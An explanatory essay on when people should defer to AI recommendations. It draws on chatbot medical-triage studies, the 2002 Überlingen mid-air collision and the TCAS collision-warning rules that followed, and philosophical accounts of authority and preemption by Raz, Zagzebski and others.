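# Epistemic Authority of AI Recommendations: When Deference Is Justified

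## What it means to defer to an AI recommendation

To defer is to adopt another's judgement because it is theirs, without settling the question on one's own reasons. A patient, for example, may defer to a radiologist about a shadow on a scan. Philosophers have long asked when deference is reasonable and how far it should go, mostly with human advisers in mind. AI systems now advise people on many of the same matters, including medical symptoms, storm forecasts and bail decisions. Some of these systems are more accurate than the person they advise, and a few are more accurate than any human expert. The person must therefore decide when to adopt the system's recommendation and when to rely on their own judgement.

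Suppose a 36-year-old man with asthma is wheezing and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. He describes this to ChatGPT Health, the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, and it advises him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested 16 versions of this hypothetical case, varying details such as race and sex, and the system gave that advice in 15 of them. Three physicians had judged that the man belonged in an emergency department. Now suppose the man also disagrees with the system. He has had many attacks, this one seems different, and he is inclined to go to hospital tonight.

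Deferring to an AI recommendation can help or harm a patient. In KIOS's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026), a public-radio report, New York business owner Bethany Crystal describes waking from a nap with red spots all over her legs. ChatGPT told her that she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. She had a rare autoimmune disorder that can lower the number of platelets in the blood, and she says she might not have reached the emergency room in time if its warning had been less forceful. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who relied on ChatGPT's mistaken reading of the symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply, and was treated late as a result.

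### Four uses of one answer

The man with asthma can respond to the advice to wait in several ways, and people who argue about "trusting AI" often have different responses in mind.

A patient can use an AI recommendation as a prompt to investigate. If the answer surprises him, he blows into a peak-flow meter or calls a nurse, then acts on what he learns. Even a mediocre system can be useful in this way, because he doesn't rely on its answer being right.

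He can treat it as evidence to weigh alongside everything else he knows. How much weight it deserves depends partly on how often the system tells people who really are in danger to wait. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this attack both with and without clinical measurements and found that the system gave that advice in 28 of 32 responses, or 87.5%. Suppose he starts out thinking there is an even chance he is in danger, and the system tells everyone who is not in danger to wait. Hearing "wait" should then lower his estimate from 50% to about 47% (0.875 divided by 1.875). If the system missed only one such emergency in twenty, the same advice should lower his estimate to about 5%.

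He can adopt the system's judgement, which is deference in the strict sense. He believes that he can wait because that was the system's answer, and he stops asking himself whether this attack is worse than the others. Someone who gives the answer very heavy weight may end up with the same belief, but the two would respond differently to another symptom. Someone weighing the answer would count the symptom as further evidence, while someone deferring would keep his belief unless the symptom gave him a reason to doubt the system.

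A patient can instead delegate the decision to the machine, so that no person judges the individual case. For example, a service might read the patient's breathing from a wristband and decide by itself whether to send an ambulance. The patient must decide beforehand whether to trust the service with every attack, whereas a person who defers can decide each time whether to follow the recommendation.

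### Belief, action and expertise

"See a doctor within 48 hours" combines a belief (he is probably not in danger now) with a view about what to do given that belief. Philosophers distinguish two corresponding kinds of authority. An epistemic authority is a person or thing whose judgement on a question gives others special reason to believe it, because the authority is better placed to get the answer right. A practical authority is a person or thing whose directives give others reason to act as directed. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the two share a structure, and they often go together. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, gives the example of the head of a fire department, who has the power to give orders because she knows more than others about fires. But one kind of authority can also exist without the other. A firefighter can obey an order he thinks is mistaken, because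 obeying an order doesn't require believing it is right, whereas taking someone's word for something does require believing it.

In the asthma case, what the man should do depends not only on what he believes but also on how bad each kind of error would be, including whether the harm could be undone. A needless trip to hospital would take up his evening, while a missed respiratory failure could kill him. Suppose he counts the missed emergency as 50 times as bad as the needless trip. Then he should go whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the system's reassurances are right 95% of the time, that chance is still 5%. He can therefore consistently accept its judgement in full, believe that he is probably fine, and go to the hospital anyway.

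Some choices also depend on what the person wants. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, mentions a patient choosing between living as long as possible and living a shorter time in better health, a choice that medical accuracy alone can't settle. Accuracy also varies with the question. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) ranks doctors ahead of AI at weighing treatment options.

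Authority is also different from expertise. Jäger takes his definition of an expert from the philosopher Alvin Goldman: someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people do, and a very substantial number of true ones. Unlike this more or less absolute standard, authority is relative to the person who defers. A grandmother who knows how fish breathe can be an authority for her grandchild without being a zoologist. But an authority must be substantially more reliable than the person deferring, so Jäger would not normally call an adviser who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

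Authority is also narrower than expertise. According to *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025), expertise covers a whole field, while a person's authority on a particular question depends on how well founded their belief about that question is. ChatGPT Health is a much better source than the man on what a raised carbon dioxide reading means, but he has evidence it lacks about how tonight's attack compares with his last ten.

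Because authority is relative, experts can have authorities too, and by 2026 this was no longer hypothetical. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes a test that Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, built with colleagues. They asked other physicists for real problems with unpublished solutions, each of which would take someone at the top of the field about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra agreed with the answer key on nearly 90% of them. When the physicists gave it their own solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong, it correctly replied that the errors were theirs. Its true score was 49 out of 50, at a cost of less than $3 per correct answer. Physicists can treat such a reply as a reason to recheck the disputed step, but an expert who has no time to do that is in much the same position as a layperson. Many laypeople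 are already in that position, since more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about their health, by OpenAI's count in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that a system could be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert.

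If an AI can be an epistemic authority, two questions remain, which Jäger lists separately: how a person can identify an authority, and what it means to give its views special weight. Two patients might agree that a chatbot knows far more medicine than they do but disagree about how to respond, with one setting her own reasons aside while the other keeps weighing his. A patient who mistakes a confident quack for a doctor has misidentified an authority, and better rules for responding to authorities will not help him.

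### Reliable on average, reliable in this case

Most claims that an AI system is accurate are about its average reliability, meaning how often it is right across all cases of a kind. The person who has to decide needs to know its case reliability, which is how likely it is to be right in a case like the present one, given its score and the circumstances. A system's case reliability can differ greatly from its average reliability.

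Suppose an AI system makes recommendations in 1,000 cases, 100 of which belong to a group that anyone can recognise in advance, such as people whose symptoms are getting worse by the hour. The system is right in 890 of the 900 ordinary cases and 60 of the 100 worsening ones, which is 95% overall but 60% in the worsening group. A user who is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case would get 800 cases right by never deferring, 950 by always deferring, and 970 (890 plus 80) by deferring only in the ordinary cases. The user can get the extra 20 right only by being able to tell beforehand which cases are which.

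Real systems show the same pattern, though less starkly. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 respiratory questions, a third of which described emergencies (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026).

| System | Acceptable advice on urgency, all questions | Same, emergencies only | Emergencies rated less urgent than they were |
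|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 84.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 72.0% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 75.3% | 62.0% | 22.0% |

The averages depend on the mix of questions. A third of the test questions were emergencies, which does not match what real patients ask. Grok 4.1 gave acceptable advice on 82 of the 100 questions that were not emergencies. If only one question in twenty were an emergency, its average would rise from 75% to 81%, even though its advice in emergencies would be no better.

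Case reliability is harder to measure, because the more closely a group of cases resembles the one at hand, the fewer of them have been tested. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health was right on 93% of semi-urgent cases and only 48% of emergencies. Even emergencies are too broad a group, since the system missed none of the textbook ones, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, in 128 responses. The 48% comes from only four written cases covering two conditions.

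Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, also object to the exam-like format, which forced the system to pick one of four letters. On their own asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 runs when it had to give a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. Yet when they ran the original cases with the original prompts on six other models, eight of the twelve answers to the asthma case without measurements were not urgent enough, while the models made no such errors on the other three emergencies. The exact error rate is therefore uncertain, but the weakness looks real, and it affects cases like that of the man with the inhaler.

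A system's stated confidence would help him if it were calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. But a system can also be calibrated on average and miscalibrated for a subgroup. If the system in the thousand cases attached 95% confidence to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated overall but badly overconfident about the people who were getting worse.

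### When a reason to believe gives way

A defeater is a reason to give up a belief that one had support for. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the belief that outweighs its support. If the man's lips turn blue, he has strong evidence that he is in danger, however good the system is. An undercutting defeater shows that the support is unreliable. If he rereads his message and sees that he typed one puff of the inhaler where he meant four, he has no new evidence that he is in danger, but he now has little more reason to think he is safe than he had before he asked.

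Undercutting defeaters can be less obvious than a typing error. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark in which family or friends played down the symptoms, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 borderline responses, compared with 8 of 240 without the remark. So a man who mentioned that his brother thinks his symptoms are nothing has some reason to discount the answer. Someone who learns that they belong to the 60% group also has some reason to discount it.

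Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that a person should defer by default to a system of proven superiority, but should withhold or revisit that deference if there is a defeater. There is a defeater if the question lies outside the domain where the system has proved itself, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the person has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

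The man's sense that this attack is different could be a reason of that last kind if it rests on evidence, such as ten earlier attacks that the inhaler stopped. Unease alone is a poor guide. If the user in the thousand cases overrode the system whenever they felt uneasy, and their unease was unrelated to its errors, their number of right answers would fall from 950 back towards 800.

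## Aircraft collision warnings and the service conception of authority

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had followed its onboard collision-avoidance system, and the other had followed the air traffic controller. International rules now require pilots to follow the system when the two conflict. Joseph Raz's theory of authority explains how such a rule can be justified, but the accident is a hard test for the theory because the crew that followed the system also died.

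### Two crews, two instructions

A Tupolev Tu-154M was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. The Zurich controller responsible for them was working alone while his colleague rested, and he was also guiding a delayed Airbus on a second screen. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alarm that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision.

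Each aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft. If there is a risk of collision, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the flights from recorders, radio and radar. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes the last 50 seconds as follows.

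| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts instructing the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS advises "climb, climb" | TCAS advises "descend, descend"; crew complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent by radio; the controller does not hear |
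| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot raised the advisory again eight seconds before the collision, but nobody acted on it. The BFU believes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. It also suggests that the pilot in command may not have known that TCAS normally sends the other aircraft the opposite way.

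A conscientious pilot could have found support in the rules in force that night for following either the controller or the TCAS advisory. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The Tupolev's manual ranked controllers' instructions above TCAS for avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. ICAO (2002), however, cites ICAO training guidance from 1997, under which a pilot who receives conflicting instructions should follow the advisory.

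### How the advice comes about

TCAS works independently of controllers and ground equipment. It sends radio signals to the transponders of other aircraft, works out their distance from the time each reply takes, and receives their altitude in the reply. Every second it recalculates how long remains until its own aircraft and the other are closest. At high altitude it issues a traffic warning when about 48 seconds remain and a resolution advisory at about 35 seconds, if it predicts they will pass too close.

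The two TCAS computers then coordinate by radio, so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other to descend. Where possible, the system selects advisories that keep the flight paths from crossing. Over Überlingen the Boeing was at most 50 feet lower, so its crew received the advisory to descend. The design assumes that a pilot will begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

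TCAS can also reverse its advice if a crew does the opposite of what it advised, but the version on these aircraft could do so only after one aircraft had moved more than 100 feet past the other in the direction of the new advice. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS did not reverse its advice. The European air traffic agency Eurocontrol simulated the encounter with a modification that engineers had developed before the accident. The modified system reversed its advice early enough to prevent the collision if the Boeing's crew had complied.

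The successor to TCAS, called ACAS X, chooses its advice differently. TCAS applies rules and thresholds that engineers wrote. For ACAS X, engineers instead specify how bad each outcome is and how aircraft are likely to move, and a computer works out which advice has the lowest expected cost. It begins at the moment when the aircraft are closest, where the outcome is known, and works backwards a second at a time. At each step it solves

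V(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

Here s is the current situation, such as the difference in altitude, the climb rates and the time remaining. The letter a stands for a possible advisory (or none), C is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that situation s′ will follow, allowing for pilots who respond late. V is the lowest expected cost from that point on. A computer does these calculations in advance and stores the results in a table, which the system uses in flight.

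Suppose the engineers count disturbing a crew with an alert as 1 unit of harm and a collision as 10,000. If an alert would reduce the chance of collision from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 3 units with silence and 2 with an alert (1 from the disturbance and 1 from the remaining risk), so the system should alert. If the alert would only reduce the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the expected harm is 1 unit with silence and 1.5 with an alert, so the system should stay silent. People therefore decide how to weigh a collision against a disturbance, but they do it years before the encounter.

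Engineers can inspect TCAS's rules and check ACAS X's table against the probabilities and penalties used to compute it. This makes it easier to say when pilots should follow either system's advice than when users should follow advice from a chatbot like ChatGPT Health. Such chatbots learned their answers from examples, while TCAS and ACAS X did not.

### The rule since the collision

In August 2002 ICAO urged its member states to stress that pilots must comply with advisories even against a controller's instruction. Its reasons were that the controller may not know about the advisory and that the other aircraft may be manoeuvring in the complementary direction. ICAO reports that it approved amended procedures to apply from 2003. Under the adopted text, a pilot must respond to an advisory immediately, follow it even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and never manoeuvre in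 the opposite direction.

The rule has exceptions. A pilot need not follow an advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, windshear (a sudden change in the wind) or nearby ground take precedence over it. The European rule, which the UK retains in the Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, has the same structure.

Seeing the other aircraft no longer exempts a pilot from following an advisory. The Boeing's operator had allowed its pilots to disregard one if they had identified the other aircraft and were certain they did not need to change course. ICAO now warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and that appearances can mislead, especially at night. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, reports that some crews have nevertheless read their manuals as permission to trust their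 eyes. It calls a timely response by the crew the single most important factor in how well the system performs.

### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz argues that authority, which subjects one person's will to another's, is justified when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. He calls this the service conception, and aircraft collision warnings show how its parts fit together.

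The dependence thesis says that an authority's directives should be based on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The Tupolev's pilots already had strong reason to stay clear of the Boeing before TCAS issued an advisory, and the system calculates how to do that. An advisory to climb to save the airline fuel would not meet this condition.

The dependence thesis also helps to explain the exceptions. Pilots have reasons to avoid not only other aircraft but also stalling or hitting a mountain, and TCAS takes little account of these other reasons. It uses a radar altimeter to hold back some advisories near the ground, but it isn't a terrain warning system. The rule gives priority to other instruments when they cover reasons that TCAS largely leaves out.

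According to *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017), directives must come from the authority's own attempt to assess and weigh the subject's reasons. This part of the thesis fits a machine awkwardly, because TCAS makes no such attempt, except in the sense that its engineers did when they designed it. But Kirby also quotes Raz comparing obedience to authority with using "technical devices", since in both cases people use their own judgement to decide what to rely on. The simplest description is that the regulator has the practical authority and has used it to require pilots to follow a device.

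Raz's main test is the normal justification thesis. A person normally has authority over someone who is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to them by accepting that person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The test compares these two ways of deciding across a range of cases, so a single bad outcome does not refute a claim to authority. The comparison also has to be made separately for each person. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) repeats Raz's example of a pharmacologist, who may have no reason to defer to the law about which drugs are safe but should still defer to it on other subjects.

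A pilot is poorly placed to make a better decision than TCAS. The Tupolev and the Boeing were closing at about 365 metres per second. When the advisories came, the Boeing looked about as large from the Tupolev as a 2.3-millimetre bead seen from a metre away. The Tupolev's crew had already spotted it, but at night, with no horizon or ground to compare it with, they couldn't safely judge its altitude or path. The BFU accepts that in principle the pilot should make the final decision, but concludes that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS can give.

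The controller had better information than the pilots but worse information than TCAS provided. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, while TCAS recalculated every second. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet when it had already left that level, because his screen did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. FlightGlobal also cites this radar delay as the reason to trust TCAS over a controller, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

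### Replacing reasons instead of adding to them

Suppose a pilot accepts all this and treats the advisory as one strong consideration among several. He weighs it against the controller's instruction and his own impression of the other aircraft's lights, and he descends if those two together outweigh it.

Raz thinks this misunderstands authority. According to his preemption thesis, a legitimate directive replaces the reasons it was supposed to take into account. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains the idea through Raz's comparison with a court. The judge hears the opposing reasons and the verdict replaces them, so weighing them again afterwards would amount to retrying the case.

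Raz explains preemption with exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. A directive to climb gives the pilot a reason to climb and also a reason not to act on, for example, the impression that the other aircraft is higher, however strong a reason that impression seems to be. The directive excludes only reasons about where the other aircraft is, so the pilot can still act on a stall warning.

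In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas (2011) describe a driver who treats the posted speed limit as binding instead of working out a safe speed for each stretch of road. She probably drives better over the years than if she judged each stretch herself, even if the limit is too low on some of them.

Preemption applies less neatly to the controller's instruction. TCAS never received it, so the TCAS advisory can't have reflected it in the way a judge's ruling reflects testimony. However, the controller based the instruction on the aircraft's positions and altitudes, and TCAS had more recent data on those. Giving the instruction extra weight would have meant counting an older reading of the same facts. A controller could in principle have information that TCAS lacks, such as the position of an aircraft whose transponder has failed. The rule excludes that information even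 in the rare cases where it would help, in order to stop pilots from following the controller in all the cases where that would be a mistake.

Like a firefighter under orders, a pilot is free to think an advisory is wrong, but he may not act on that thought during those 35 seconds. The next section discusses the harder question of whether an authority should replace someone's reasons for *believing* something.

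Raz adds an independence condition, which says that authority is justified only where it is better to conform to the reasons than to decide for oneself. People have an interest in shaping their own lives, so an adviser does not gain authority over someone's choice of career or spouse just because the adviser would choose better. A collision warning meets this condition easily. Pilots do not need to choose a climb themselves in order to shape their own lives, and the Tupolev's 60 passengers had an interest only in the decision being right, whoever made it. The condition is much harder to meet in moral and political choices.

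### Why half-following is the worst policy

The Boeing's crew did what Raz's theory and the present rule would require. They began their descent within two seconds of the advisory and reached the required rate of descent in 12 seconds. If they had ignored TCAS, as the Tupolev's crew did, everyone would probably have lived.

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing ignores TCAS and stays level |
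|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | Safe separation, in Eurocontrol's simulation | Roughly 750 feet apart |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Collision | Roughly 1,100 feet apart |

The 1,100 feet is the difference between the Boeing's cruising altitude and the altitude at which the aircraft collided. The 750 feet assumes that the Tupolev climbed at the standard rate for about half a minute. The aircraft stay apart in three of the four combinations and collide only when the Boeing's crew follows the collision warning system while the Tupolev's crew follows the controller.

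Encouraging pilots to follow advisories more often can therefore make flying more dangerous before it makes it safer. Suppose each crew in a conflict follows its advisory with probability p, independently of the other, and otherwise obeys the controller. The chance that they split, with one crew following its advisory and the other obeying the controller, is 2p(1 − p). This is zero when no crews follow advisories, 50% when half do, 18% when nine in ten do, and about 2% when 99 in 100 do. Not every split leads to a collision, as the table shows, but a pilot has no way of knowing at the time whether a particular split will.

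This is a serious objection to leaving the choice to each pilot's discretion, even if every pilot is sensible. Learmount describes a near miss in which the crew of an Airbus A319 followed its advisory to climb, while the pilots of a Boeing 767, whose advisory was to descend, obeyed a controller who had just told them to climb. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

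A rule that everyone must obey the controller would also prevent one pilot from following TCAS while the other follows the controller, so the need for coordination alone doesn't justify giving TCAS priority. The case for TCAS is stronger because it has fresher data and intervenes when the controller's work has already gone wrong, perhaps because he is looking at a different screen. Raz argues that much of the case for governments' authority rests on their ability to coordinate people, so a government that nobody obeys can seldom be legitimate. Similarly, each pilot's reason to follow TCAS depends on other pilots following it, and a binding rule helps to create the conditions that justify the rule.

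### Does knowing better give a right to direct?

A common objection to Raz is that being wiser than other people does not entitle a person to give them orders. An off-duty captain travelling as a passenger may be a better pilot than the one at the controls, but the crew have no duty to obey the passenger's instructions.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall has developed this thought into a rival theory, which Star and Delmas discuss. Darwall agrees with Raz that authority creates preemptive reasons, but argues that it does so only where someone has the standing to make a demand and hold others responsible for meeting it. Superior knowledge can't give someone this standing, and a person whose foot is being stepped on has it whether or not they know more than the person stepping on it. If Darwall is right, the normal justification thesis explains why it is wise to follow someone but not why anyone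 owes them obedience.

Star and Delmas side with Raz. On their reading of his view, the speed limit gives drivers a genuine preemptive reason because following it helps them conform to the reasons they already have. The aviation case supports them about the reason to comply, since a pilot has ample reason to defer to the advisory without believing that the computer has any rights. But Darwall's point matters once something goes wrong. A pilot who ignores TCAS must answer to the passengers, the other crew, the airline and the regulator, not to TCAS, and the regulator's rule turns a wise practice into a duty. No such rule backs the captain in 14C, who would also wreck coordination by competing with the crew.

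An AI system therefore does not gain a right to be obeyed just because its advice is better than its user's own judgment. The user may have a strong reason to follow the advice, but any duty to do so has to come from people or institutions with the standing to impose one.

### Would a good habit do better?

Quigley accepts that people often do better by following authority than by deliberating, but rejects exclusionary reasons because of "accidental expertise": someone with no general expertise may happen to know that a rule gives the wrong result in a particular case. Suppose a government reasonably bans travel between districts during a pandemic. A woman lives a few streets from a sick relative who can't get proper care, but the district boundary runs between them. She knows no epidemiology and accepts that the government is better placed to design travel rules, but she can see that the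 boundary's exact position has little bearing on whether she should help her relative. If the ban excludes her reasons for crossing, it gives the wrong answer.

Raz could reply that the ban has no authority in cases like hers. But then she has to weigh the merits of each case to find out whether the ban binds her, and exclusionary reasons were supposed to keep her from acting on that kind of thinking. Quigley concludes that people should instead cultivate a habit of obedience. They would follow the rule automatically until a "red light", a sign of something unusual, prompts them to stop and think.

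Much of this describes good pilots. Nobody can reason about authority in five seconds, so pilots rely on a trained response to get the aircraft moving. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course but had no simulator practice, and their airline reported that they had never had a TCAS encounter in flight.

Habits that any unusual sign can interrupt would be dangerous here, though. A controller urgently repeating an instruction to descend is a very conspicuous red light, and so is the sight of another aircraft in what looks like the wrong place. If each crew decides for itself which signs count, sometimes one will follow its collision warning and the other won't. The aviation rule deals with this by listing the red lights beforehand: danger to the aircraft from complying, and the stall, windshear and ground warnings.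 Pilots must still judge whether complying would endanger the aircraft, but they may not reopen the question of where the other aircraft is.

The rule also avoids Quigley's objection that nobody can tell in advance where an authority's domain ends. An advisory's domain begins when TCAS issues it, ends when TCAS announces "clear of conflict", and covers only climbing and descending. Laws about travel or health have less clear limits, and the limits of AI advice on open-ended questions are even less clear. Quigley's alternative is more attractive in those cases, especially when one person's exception endangers nobody else.

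### Must the pilot know that the machine deserves to be followed?

The Tupolev's pilot in command apparently did not regard TCAS as having priority over the controller. Did it have authority over him anyway?

Raz's later work suggests that it might not have. He argues that an authority can do its job only if people can reliably tell that it is legitimate, since otherwise they would follow the right one only by luck. Kirby reads this knowability condition as requiring both that the person actually believes the authority is legitimate and that an inquiry proportionate to the importance of the matter would show them that it is.

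Kirby argues that Raz can't comfortably keep or drop the requirement of belief. If Raz keeps it, obeying an authority is compatible with self-reliance, because people follow only those whose legitimacy they have judged for themselves. But then a government that promotes a true view of the good life has no authority over citizens who reject that view, and Raz wants to say that it can have authority over them. If he drops the requirement, the government keeps its authority, but citizens may be bound by something they judge that they should ignore.

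Whether authority requires belief affects how we describe the pilot's mistake. If it does, TCAS had no authority over him, and the failure lay with those who hadn't given him good grounds to recognise it as an authority. If it doesn't, TCAS had authority and he failed to recognise it. The BFU's findings support the same remedy either way. It named the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations as a systemic cause of the accident, and recommended clear rules and better training. People can meet the belief condition years before a flight by studying how the system works and how it has performed, so they don't need to establish its legitimacy again while two aircraft converge.

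Placani doubts that people can often know that Raz's conditions hold, even when they have time to check. One worry is that the normal justification thesis supports only acceptance, not belief, because it may show that someone would do well to act *as if* an authority were legitimate without showing that it is. A second is that people may be unable to compare the value of getting an answer right with the value of deciding for themselves. The third is that "right reason" is often so vague that nobody can tell whether following the authority has improved matters. Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina, where a member might reasonably wonder what the right policy on inflatable slides is.

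These worries have much less force in a cockpit. Safety requires only that the pilot act as if the advisory were authoritative, since the aircraft climbs even if the pilot privately has doubts. Almost everyone would agree that 71 lives matter more than a pilot's freedom to choose a direction. Success is also easy to define and measure, because recorders show how far apart the aircraft passed. ICAO could cite monitoring of real encounters as evidence that the system had made flying safer. Placani's doubts apply more strongly to advice about how to live or whom to vote for, where there may be no agreed measure of success and deciding for oneself may matter a great deal.

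### The same machine with less authority

TCAS has this authority only when it issues a resolution advisory. Pilots must not manoeuvre on a traffic warning alone, even though it comes from the same computer and concerns the same aircraft as the advisory that may follow. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 22* reports that some did, ignoring controllers' instructions after a traffic warning or after noticing an aircraft on the display. Until they receive a resolution advisory, pilots must obey the controller, who is planning several minutes ahead for all the traffic in the area.

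The circumstances explain the difference. A pilot who receives an advisory has only seconds to act, too few to consult the controller or work out the other aircraft's path. Evidence from monitoring and simulation favors the machine's advice over the alternatives available in that time. The other crew is probably receiving the complementary advice, so a pilot who departs from the advisory puts them at risk as well. The regulator has also specified in advance which dangers override the advisory, and the rule gives pilots no discretion to refuse it on other grounds. A traffic warning, by contrast, gives no direction to follow and does not coordinate the aircraft's movements.

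Unlike a pilot who receives a collision warning, the man with asthma from the previous section has time to phone a nurse, no other patient's safety depends on his choice matching theirs, and nobody has given him a tested list of symptoms that should override the chatbot. He has also asked whether he is in danger, so he has to decide what to believe as well as what to do.

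## Should an authority's judgement replace one's own reasons or be weighed with them?

A pilot can follow a collision warning that he privately doubts, but someone who asks whether his symptoms are dangerous wants to know what to believe. Philosophers disagree about what he should do with his own reasons once an authority has answered. On the preemption view, the authority's judgement replaces those reasons. On the total evidence view, he should treat it as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else he knows. The two views usually lead to the same answer, so much of the dispute is about how often they give different answers and what is lost when they do.

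### From directives to beliefs

Linda Zagzebski, whose 2012 book on epistemic authority started much of the current debate, restated Raz's theses about directives as theses about beliefs. In her version of the normal justification thesis, quoted in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018), another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what that person believes than by trying to work it out myself. Zagzebski replaces Raz's dependence thesis with the requirement that the authority form the belief in a way I would conscientiously think worth imitating. She keeps his preemption thesis and applies it to reasons for belief. The reason an authority's belief gives me is also independent of content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite.

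"Conscientiously" means using one's faculties as well as one can to reach the truth, so a person can be conscientious and still trust the wrong people. Zagzebski also offers a second test, which requires only that the borrowed belief survive the person's own later reflection. Lackey objects that a member of a white supremacist group could easily pass that test, because the group's teaching shapes the reflection. The test about truth is more plausible, and the main argument for preemption relies on it.

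A person who replaces her own reasons with an authority's judgement can still remember them. Zagzebski gives the analogy of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is in a hurry and that a fine would be expensive, but neither fact plays a part in her decision. Similarly, a patient who accepts a diagnosis may remember why he suspected something else, but he no longer bases his belief on those reasons. Philosophers say that the authority's word "screens off" his other reasons.

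McMyler, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, points out that Zagzebski's first examples are about someone who trusts another person's way of forming beliefs more than her own, rather than about expert testimony. That makes the theory easier to apply to machines, because a program may have a better way of reaching answers than its user even if it cannot vouch for them as a human witness does.

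### The track record in numbers

Raz gave the main argument for preemption, and Zagzebski adopted it. The argument concerns someone who knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than he does. He makes up his own mind first, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight where the two disagree. His error rate falls to the authority's in cases where the extra weight changes his mind, but stays as high as before in cases where it doesn't. He would do better to accept the authority's answer every time.

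Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70% correctly, and your errors are independent of the authority's. The expected results for 100 questions are as follows.

| | Authority right | Authority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **You right** | 63 | 7 |
| **You wrong** | 27 | 3 |

You and the authority disagree on 34 questions, and the authority is right on 27 of them. If you always follow it, you make 10 errors. If you keep your own view on a random quarter of the disagreements, then on average you correct 1.75 of the authority's mistakes but replace 6.75 of its right answers with wrong ones, so you make 15 errors.

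Zagzebski compares this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to match the frequencies, choosing green about three times in four, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time.

Raz assumes that the person has no other relevant information. Someone who does have some can use it to choose which disagreements to override. Suppose you can recognise 6 of the 34 disagreements in advance, perhaps because they all involve a local custom you know well. If you are right in 4 of the 6, overriding the authority in those cases alone cuts your errors from 10 to 8. If you are right in only 2, your errors rise to 12. Overriding therefore helps only in a recognisable subset where you are right more than half the time, which is a demanding standard for someone who is right in about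 a fifth of disagreements overall.

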